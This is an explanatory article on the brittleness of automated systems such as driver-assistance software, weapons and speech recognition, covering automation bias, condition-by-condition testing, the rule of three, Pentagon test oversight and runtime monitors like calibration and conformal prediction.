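# Brittleness of automated systems and human oversight of their failures

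## What brittleness is and why people are asked to guard against it

An automated system is brittle when it works well under the conditions its makers designed, trained or tested it for but fails abruptly outside them. For example, speech-recognition software may recognise a sentence spoken by someone from New York City but fail on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. Cummings (2021) gives this example in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* and attributes brittleness to algorithms that cannot adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. Such a failure is an annoyance on a telephone line, but in a car, a weapon or an intelligence report it can kill someone or mislead a government. Organisations that use automation in these fields usually rely on a person to catch the failure.

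Engineers use the term "operating envelope" for the conditions under which a system has been shown to work. For vehicles, the formal term is "operational design domain". Brittleness concerns how a system behaves at the edge of that envelope, and ordinary performance figures provide little information about this.

### How an average hides the failures

Every detector makes some mistakes, but brittle failures cluster in particular conditions. If mistakes were random, a user could treat the error rate as a small constant risk, and a second look would usually correct a mistake.

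Suppose a company tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 camera images, of which 9,800 are clear and 200 have glare from a low sun. The detector is right on 99.5% of the clear images (9,751 of them) and 40% of the images with glare (80 of them). Its overall accuracy is 98.3% (9,831 images). Of the 169 errors, 120 come from the 2% of images with glare.

On a road where 30% of scenes have glare, the same detector's accuracy is 0.70 × 99.5% + 0.30 × 40%, or about 82%. If *g* is the share of scenes with glare, accuracy is 0.995 − 0.595*g*, so the headline score depends on the mix of images that the testers happened to collect. For a driver facing the sun, the relevant accuracy is 40%, whatever the overall score.

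Repeated images also help less than the overall error rate would imply. If errors were random at the overall rate of 1.7%, the detector would miss three images in a row about five times in a million. In glare, where it misses 60% of images, it would miss three in a row at least 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and probably more often, because successive images show much the same glare.

The same problem affects comparisons between machines and people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on military uses of AI, Jatho and Kroll (2022) imagine a targeting system that is right 98% of the time, compared with 88% for a trained person. They ask whether an operator under fire can infer from this that the machine is better in the situation at hand. The operator cannot, because a machine that is more accurate overall may still be less accurate in that situation.

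In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finished a first-stage inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne matter that obscures the view. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras could not see well or gave no alert until immediately before impact. A failure that a system neither detects nor reports to its user is called a silent failure. NHTSA has moved the case to a fuller engineering analysis and has not yet found a defect. The nine crashes, among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, show that this pattern occurs on public roads, but they give no crash rate for glare because nobody has compared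 them with the distance driven in it.

### Where brittleness comes from

Some failures happen because a system's rules don't cover a situation. Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that met a lorry backing up slowly to gain room. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to give way, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the two collided.

Machine learning replaces many hand-written rules with patterns that software extracts from labelled examples, so it can fail in a different way. The software may learn any regularity that predicts the label in its training images, including ones that no person would rely on, and it can fail when that regularity no longer holds. For example, it may not recognize a motorcycle lying on the road after an accident. Cummings also cites researchers who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and got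 a vision algorithm to classify it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An input unlike the data on which a system was trained or tested is called out-of-distribution. The software usually returns an answer for such inputs anyway, which Jatho and Kroll call "baseless guidance".

Sensors can also lose their signal when snow covers lane markings, a branch hides part of a sign, or the sun washes out an image. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings notes that the time of day can greatly change how a self-driving car handles a given piece of road, possibly because the sun is at a different angle.

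Finally, a model can become less accurate because the world changes after training, as when new vehicles and road layouts appear or a company moves its fleet to a city with different buses. Engineers call this model drift. A related mismatch led to a crash in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, its model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus. The car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had located the bus correctly, but the software rejected the reading, so having a second sensor does not guarantee that a system will avoid such errors.

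The common response is to collect more examples of whatever went wrong. This repairs the known fault, and any single example above may no longer defeat a current system. But Jatho and Kroll report that training on one kind of image distortion, such as dirt on the lens, does not improve performance on other kinds. In war, an opponent will also look for conditions nobody trained for. Cummings goes further and argues that machine learning entirely lacks top-down reasoning, the use of expectation and context to fill in what the senses miss. That diagnosis fits the vision systems of 2021 better than AI in general today. The case for oversight does not depend on this diagnosis, because a system's makers can be unaware of its limits whatever causes them.

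### The supervisor and what the job requires

The usual remedy is to put a person in charge of the machine, which is appealing because people can recognize things they see only in part. A driver who sees half a lane marking under snow can infer the rest, and one who sees a stop sign partly hidden by leaves still knows to stop.

To catch a failure, a supervisor must know where the system is likely to fail, be paying attention when it does, and have time to act. The time available, which engineers call the time budget, runs from the first sign that a person must act to the moment when action comes too late. A driver who doesn't know that glare impairs the cameras has no particular reason to watch more closely at sunset, and an alert that sounds just before a crash is little help even to an attentive driver.

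### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case against relying on such a supervisor is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, but they automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, above all handling abnormal conditions, which is the hardest.

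Automation meanwhile removes the practice that those tasks require. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily recall only what they recall often. Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills.

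The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must immediately take over from an automatic controller has to act on minimal information, when something has probably gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company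 installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the decision, since the operator then has no sound basis for judging whether the computer decided well.

Her remedies depended on how fast things go wrong. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where failure takes only a few seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In intermediate cases, operators need regular hands-on control or practice in a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has anticipated. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", since a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. On her account, the most successful systems may need the greatest spending on training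 because they rarely need a person to intervene.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument and reports no experiment, but others have since supplied support. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, judges the problems still unresolved in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*. He cites work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. The "impossible task" is the part of the argument that applies least well to other systems, such as cars. It holds where the machine works from more information than the person can take in, but a driver can see a lorry that the cameras have missed without knowing how the software works. For driving, the loss of attention and the shortage of time are more serious problems. An analyst looking at a computer's summary of a million messages is much closer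 to Bainbridge's operator.

### What exactly the person has to do

"Human oversight" covers quite different jobs. For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE defines six levels of automation in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the duties of the person in the car at each level.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
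|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives and watches the road |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Either steers, or brakes and accelerates | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Watches the road, steps in as needed and remains responsible |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, and asks for help when it cannot continue | Stays available to take over on request |
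| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives within a limited service area | Rides |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for detecting problems shifts from the driver to the system. A Level 3 system must also request a takeover, in which the driver resumes control, so safety depends on how well the system detects its own limits and how much warning it gives. Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name, and NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

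An SAE level of driving automation describes the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever the person actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Classifying a car as Level 2 therefore establishes who should be watching the road, but not whether anyone is.

For weapons, the main distinction is between an operator who must approve each action, which people in the field call being "in the loop", and one who can veto an action, which they call being "on the loop". The governing directive in the United States is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's part in choosing and engaging targets, and less on technical sophistication. One category, the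 operator-supervised weapon, gives the operator a veto. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the definition, which covers weapons that an operator can override but that "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation".

If the operator does nothing because they are distracted or out of time, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a weapon subject to veto goes ahead. Requiring approval is therefore safer against a wrongful attack, although people may die if the incoming missile is real. An operator who approves everything is no more of a check than one who never vetoes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that people routinely conflate the terms for these arrangements, "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised."

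Other systems, called decision-support systems, analyse information or recommend a course of action and leave the decision to a person. Most software for intelligence analysis works this way. Errors in these systems do harm only if somebody accepts them, but a wrong recommendation generally looks just like a right one, with nothing as visible as a swerving car to draw attention to it. Under pressure, a person may also accept a recommendation without questioning it, so that the system in effect makes the decision. Jatho and Kroll discuss a US general's proposal for a tank sight that identifies the target while the gunner decides whether to fire, and they doubt that a gunner in battle would stop to question the identification.

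### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. The two overlap, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat automation bias as a tendency towards overreliance, but the distinction is still useful. A driver who reads email while the car steers itself is over-relying on it without having weighed any evidence, whereas an official who sides with the computer despite having contrary evidence shows automation bias.

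The resulting errors take two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues include driving accidents in this category, among them the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel, did not prevent the collision. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output. The British Post Office scandal is a large-scale example, though the software was not AI. A faulty accounting system showed money missing from local branches, and 736 people who ran them were wrongly prosecuted despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct output, as Kahn and colleagues show with the US Navy's Aegis weapons system.

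The two errors need different defences. A better alarm can prevent an error of omission if the system detects that it is failing. It doesn't help an official who already has a confident but wrong answer on the screen. That official needs independent evidence to check the answer against, and a reason to check it.

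## Finding where a system fails before it is used

A supervisor can watch for a weakness only if somebody has found it. That is a job for the people who test the system, and it takes a different kind of test from the one that produces a headline accuracy. The work has six steps:

1. Write down the operating envelope in terms that someone can measure.
2. List the conditions that could break the system.
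3. Test each condition separately.
4. Test just beyond the boundary of the envelope.
5. Search deliberately for failures that nobody listed.
6. Report performance by condition, with the number of trials behind each figure.

A team that collects its test images before writing the envelope will tend to set the envelope's limits to fit whatever images it happened to collect.

### Writing down the envelope and what could break it

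An operating envelope must be specific enough for two testers to agree on whether given conditions fall inside it. "Good weather, city streets" is too vague, because they could disagree about a hazy evening. For the pedestrian detector described earlier, a usable envelope might specify visibility of at least 200 metres, rain lighter than 5 mm an hour, street lighting after dark and speeds up to 50 km/h. Testers can record all of these, and someone can check them again in service. The detector counts as unproven in any conditions the envelope doesn't cover.

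The list of threats can start from the causes of brittleness already described, such as missing rules, blinded sensors and a world that changes after training. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives the list a structure. It covers hazards that arise when every component works as specified but the design cannot cope with the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios, then improve the design or narrow the envelope until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios and produce evidence that few remain.

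The resulting catalogue is useful because it stops a team from forgetting what it has already learned, but it can contain only what people have imagined or experienced. Before the Cruise collision, a catalogue could easily have contained "bus ahead brakes" without anyone thinking to specify an articulated bus.

A search for possible failures should also cover the people who work with the system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose drawing a diagram of who does what, marking every point where information passes between person and machine, and asking how each exchange could go wrong. Their questions include whether the machine's errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input changes its answer, whether its performance declines gracefully near the limits of the conditions it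 was designed for, and whether the person uses its output as the designer intended.

Larwood and colleagues work through the example of an invented airport tool that recommends a landing order when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. One failure on their list is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. They identify two possible causes, which are data near the limits of what the tool was designed to handle and a sequence that keeps changing. The controller might react by starting to ignore the tool or by following it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues offer no trial showing that teams who use this method find more failures, but the method does treat an overloaded controller as a condition to test, just as it treats fog.

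Testers also need to know which parts of a system use AI. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of military AI by a Washington think tank, warns of "hidden AI", meaning components that users and testers do not know rely on AI. It recommends that contracts require developers to disclose these components and that operators work with developers early, while a design is still easy to change.

### Testing one condition at a time

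The simplest method is to label the test data by condition and compute the accuracy for each subgroup, as in the earlier example of images with glare. It needs no new equipment and often finds the worst problem within a day. But it works only for conditions that somebody labelled and that occur often enough in the data. It is also less effective for combinations of conditions. Ten conditions make 45 pairs, and a detector that works in rain and in darkness may still fail when it is both raining and dark.

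In graded corruption, the tester adds fog, blur or noise to clean images in measured steps and plots accuracy against the strength of the damage. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) applied ten kinds of damage at ten strengths to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Lohn then ran the damaged images through five well-known neural networks without retraining them.

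The curves differed by kind of damage and by network. All five networks did worse with many small patches, which resemble snow, than with one large patch that hid the same share of the picture. One network, Inception, was comparatively stable against noise but did poorly when Lohn brightened or darkened the images. A buyer who needs a system to work at dusk therefore learns little from its performance on noisy images.

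Artificially degraded images only approximate real conditions. A filter that whitens the whole picture evenly, for example, does not reproduce the way fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Testers should check at least a few points on each curve against images taken in the real condition.

An out-of-distribution test set replaces the data entirely with data from another place, camera or group of people. Lohn illustrates this with published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system that its developers tested on several collections of recordings. The figures are the percentages of words that the software and human transcribers each got wrong.

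| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read speech (the easiest set) | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |

The software made fewer errors than people on the easiest recordings, but nearly twice as many in real noise. Anyone who had seen only the results for the easiest recordings would have misjudged how well it performs in a noisy room.

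Such a test shows a drop in performance but seldom its cause, since the new recordings differ from the old in several ways at once. Lohn also points out that the software's training data may have included similar accents, in which case the test data are not really new. With models trained on much of the public internet, testers can hardly rule this out for any published test set, so the most informative data are often those the buyer collects and keeps private.

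### Just beyond the boundary

Users will cross the boundary of the envelope, sometimes without noticing, as when visibility falls below 200 metres halfway through a journey. Testers therefore need to know how steeply performance falls beyond it, and a few rounds of tests at 180, 150 and 100 metres will usually show this.

Lohn used the image and speech results to question whether neural networks deserve their reputation for brittleness. Performance mostly declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, and Lohn considered the rate of decline not starkly different from that of people. The speech figures support the claim of gradual decline better than the comparison with people. Between the easiest recordings and real noise, the software's error rate rose sevenfold, while people's rose by a factor of 2.4. Lohn ran no human comparison for images. The networks were already old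 in 2020, so their curves are of little use for judging a current system.

A system can fail abruptly even if its accuracy falls gradually as the damage gets stronger. Lohn's graphs plot accuracy against the strength of the damage, not against time, and on the road that strength can change quickly. When a car comes round a bend into a low sun, its system's accuracy can drop from one end of the curve to the other in a second.

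Lohn's more lasting contribution is a proposal for using such curves in certification. Safety engineers already assign a system a "safety integrity level", which corresponds roughly to a tolerable rate of failure. Lohn suggested a version for unfamiliar inputs. Certifiers would sort the situations a system may meet into bands, from in-distribution through "near" and "somewhat" to "very far" out of distribution. They would estimate how often each band occurs and set the performance required in it.

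The overall failure rate is the sum of *fᵢ* × *pᵢ* over all bands, where *fᵢ* is band *i*'s share of real use and *pᵢ* is the share of inputs in that band on which the system fails. Suppose 97% of inputs are familiar and the system fails on 0.1% of them, 2.5% are slightly unfamiliar and it fails on 1% of them, and 0.5% are very unfamiliar and it fails on 20% of them. The overall failure rate is then 0.097% + 0.025% + 0.1%, or about 0.22%, and the very unfamiliar inputs account for nearly half of it.

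The proposal requires estimates of how often rare situations occur and how far they lie from the training data, and both are hard to make. Rare situations are by nature the ones with the least data. Mathematical measures of distance from the training data exist, but they may not reflect how difficult an input is for the system. The stickers on the stop sign changed little of the image, yet the software failed completely. Lohn conceded that certifiers might have to rely on judgement instead of a formula.

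Five years later, Larwood and colleagues suggest that designers could extend the operational design domain to leave a safety margin around the expected envelope, but they call validation of such domains "very challenging and an open research question". CNAS says that technical scores for military systems may also not correspond to performance in operations, so program offices should keep revising their measures with testers and operators.

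Some developers hope to avoid the problem by having the system recognise unfamiliar inputs while it runs and hand over to a person. Lohn accepts that this helps where a safe fallback exists. But a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a person, and a tester still needs to know how the car will perform.

### Searching for failures nobody listed

In adversarial search, a program looks for inputs that make the system fail. To test an image classifier, for example, the program starts with an image that the classifier labels correctly, makes a small change, keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the right label falls, and repeats this until the label is wrong. This proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often it will matter in ordinary use, because the search selects for inputs that cause errors. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since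 another search method might find a failure.

Lohn would keep deliberate attack partly separate from brittleness. Anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. Natural hazards also do not adapt: "The snow will not change the way it falls" to confuse a camera. This argument is fair for a family car, but a weapon has an opponent who will repeat whatever works. Adversarial search therefore belongs in the main test programme for military systems.

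Simulation lets a team vary the sun's angle, the rain and a pedestrian's path through thousands of combinations, including ones too dangerous to stage. A search program can steer the simulation towards near misses and so find failures much faster than random driving. But a simulator contains only the objects and physics that its makers put there. One with only rigid buses would never have exposed Cruise's error. Testers should therefore repeat a sample of the simulated tests on real hardware, including some that the system passed, because a simulator that makes a scene too easy produces no failures to investigate. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated simulation tools so that each contractor does not have to build its own.

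### How much a clean test proves

How rare a failure must be depends partly on what designers assume about the person in charge. ISO 26262 sets a vehicle function's safety level from the severity of the possible harm, the likelihood of the situation, and "controllability", or how easily someone can prevent the harm. According to Lohn's summary of the standard, a likely and life-threatening hazard requires level B if the driver can easily control it and level D if control is difficult or impossible. Those levels correspond very roughly to one failure in ten million hours and one in a hundred million, respectively. Assuming that the driver will cope can therefore raise the acceptable failure rate about tenfold, so the assumption is worth testing.

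Demonstrating such rates is harder than setting them. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a clean run rules out any value of *p* that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

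Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a limit of about 1%, but not one much lower, because a system that fails once in 200 trials on average would still pass all 300 about 22% of the time.

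*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is no deadlier requires 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

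Their other questions need more driving still. The table gives miles, with US human rates per 100 million miles in the column headings.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a test without failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
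| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone and also need simulation, scenario tests and closely watched pilot schemes. Their time estimates have dated more than their formula, because robotaxi fleets have grown well beyond 100 cars. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months. Developers would still be proving safety on the public after release, though. They will also probably change the software before the cars have driven that far, and the miles driven before the change are, strictly, evidence about the old version.

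If a system passes n trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and test reports often break this condition. For example, 3,000 consecutive frames from 30 drives are not 3,000 independent trials. If every frame in a drive shares the same light and street, the effective number may be nearer to 30, which raises the bound from 0.1% to about 10%.

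The trials must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system. The *p* in the formula is an average over the test's own mix of conditions, so the bound no longer holds when the mix changes. Suppose a detector handles 3,000 separate encounters with pedestrians without a miss, which supports a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If only 60 of the encounters had a low sun, the bound for low sun is 3/60, or 5%. On a road where 30% of encounters have a low sun, the overall failure rate could then be as high as 1.5%, fifteen times the 0.1% limit. If the test included no snow, it sets no limit on the failure rate in snow, and adding more trials in sunshine would not provide one.

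### Telling a thin test report from a sound one

The final step is to publish the results by condition. The table below uses invented figures for a pedestrian detector, and each trial is a separate encounter with a pedestrian. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Trials | Misses | Observed failure rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
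| Clear daylight | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Low sun ahead | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| Night, street lighting, dry | 600 | 6 | 1% | 2% |
| Night, street lighting, rain | 0 | – | – | No evidence |
| Fog, visibility 150 m (outside the envelope) | 100 | 40 | 40% | 49% |

The table is more useful to a driver or a buyer than the overall figure of 99.75% accuracy within the envelope, though that figure is fair. The detector scored best in low sun, but the evidence for that score is among the weakest. Nobody has tested it in rain at night, although the envelope includes those conditions. The fog result is a reason to stop using the detector when visibility drops.

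A weak test report usually gives one score without the number of trials, describes conditions in words such as "adverse weather" without measurements, and uses test data from the same collection as the training data. A report with no failures is also a bad sign. A team that searched hard and tested beyond the system's limits will almost always have found some, so their absence more likely reflects an easy test than a perfect system. A sound report identifies the software version and who chose the test cases, and it lists the conditions that were not tested.

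Long tables also need care, because the 95% applies to each row separately. Suppose a report has twelve rows of 300 trials each, and the true failure rate is 1% in every row. Each row has about a 5% chance of showing no failures by luck, and the chance that at least one row does so is about 46%. A reader who picks out the row with the fewest failures should ask for that test to be repeated before relying on it.

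### Who tests AI for the US military

A buyer can demand such a table only if someone has the staff to produce or check it. In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, oversees testing of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut functions the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), it went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and expected to save $300 million a year.

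The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office had partly recovered, to 45 civilian posts, by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although some programs left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs in fields they did not know, and that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. This testimony comes from people whose own office lost staff, and it describes the office's capacity rather than the number of faulty weapons. It still matters for AI because listing what could break a sensor takes someone who knows the field, and Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the areas where expertise is now short.

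Many new systems also bypass the office. GAO found that 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track purchasing route were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress (published by Senator Warren's office, 2026). Outsiders can also see less than before, because DOT&E has taken all its public reports off its website, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

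The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI is also short of staff. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), a month after a new strategy made speed its first priority. At that time the office had filled three of its ten posts, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

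GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases the respondents said no project requirement matched the department's principles for responsible AI. In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the projects included weapons for target recognition and for defeating camouflage. Testers normally test against requirements, so a project without a reliability requirement may never produce evidence of whether its system is reliable. However, a missing requirement does not prove that a system is brittle, and ten hand-picked projects cannot represent all 378.

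The Pentagon's general test policies also have gaps. GAO's earlier report, also titled *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), compared those policies with leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds, and made 13 recommendations. The department had acted on none of them by 12 August 2026, according to the letter from Congress. An officer or legislator who wants to know where a military AI system fails will therefore often have to ask the program office directly for test results under each condition and for the names of the people who ran the tests.

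## Getting the system to detect its own limits

Testing can show that a pedestrian detector fails in fog, but when the detector is in use, someone or something still has to notice the fog. Designers often give this job to a runtime monitor, software that runs alongside the main system, estimates whether that system is working properly and raises an alert if it isn't. The monitor has limits too, so it needs the same kind of testing as the main system.

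### Checking sensors and comparing them

The simplest monitors check whether a sensor is working. For a camera, the software can count the pixels stuck at maximum brightness, measure the contrast, and test whether successive frames are identical. These checks are fast and easy to verify, but they cover only the faults that somebody listed. Cruise's robotaxi would have passed all of them just before it hit the articulated bus, because its sensors were working.

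A second method is to compare sensors. If a radar reports an object 40 metres ahead and the cameras report an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down without first determining which. Comparison helps only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Two cameras facing the sun may both miss the same car, in which case comparing them won't reveal the error. The software must also act on the disagreement, which Cruise's software did not do.

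Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that adding radar can make a car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an article critical of Tesla, quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that radar "actually reduces signal/noise" now that camera vision is so good. Radar that reports nonexistent obstacles would cause needless braking, or needless alerts if engineers used it only to check the cameras. But the argument depends on the quality of the radar. Musk conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes.

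Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This is cheaper than adding a sensor, but networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes.

### Confidence scores

Most classifiers attach a score between 0 and 1 to each possible label, and it is tempting to read the highest score as the chance that the answer is right. That reading is correct only if the scores are calibrated, which means that for every confidence level *c*,

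P(answer is correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*.

If a system's confidence is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 detections it makes with 90% confidence should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the image classifiers of the time were often overconfident and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, largely fixed this. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. For a network choosing between two labels with raw scores of 4 and 1, confidence in the first is 95%. Setting *T* to 2 lowers it to 82% without changing which label the network picks. Engineers choose the *T* that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-out examples.

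The correction therefore suits inputs like those examples. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods on data increasingly different from the training data. Calibration got worse with all of them, and good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. Groups of independently trained networks performed best. A monitor that relies on confidence would not raise an alert if, in glare, the detector were 95% confident but right only 40% of the time.

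### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A team takes *n* labelled examples that the model did not train on. It gives each one a score that is high when the model put little probability on the correct label, such as 1 minus that probability. The team sorts the scores and picks the *k*-th smallest as a threshold *q*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate it will tolerate. For a new input *X*, the set *C*(*X*) contains every label whose score is at most *q*. If *Y* is the correct label, then

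P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 examples and α = 10%, *k* is 900. If the 900th score is 0.7, the set contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A clear image might produce the set {pedestrian}, and a murky one might produce {pedestrian, cyclist}. Designers can have the system call for a person whenever the set contains more than one label, or none.

The proof holds for a model of any quality, but it requires the new example and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, as if all 1,000 had been drawn from the same bag in random order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 900 at least 90% of the time.

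A shift in conditions breaks that assumption. Suppose 2% of the calibration images have glare, and the sets contain the correct label for 91% of clear images and 40% of images with glare. The average is the promised 90%. On the road from the earlier example, where 30% of scenes have glare, the average falls to 0.70 × 91% + 0.30 × 40%, or about 76%. The calculation does not reveal the drop, because *q* comes entirely from the old data.

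*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more common in the new conditions. This requires knowing how much more common they are, and it can't help with conditions missing from the calibration data. A team could also set a separate threshold for glare, but then the system would have to recognise glare, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to solve.

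### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data an input is. Some use low confidence in the network's prediction as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts an image into. Researchers usually summarise performance with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

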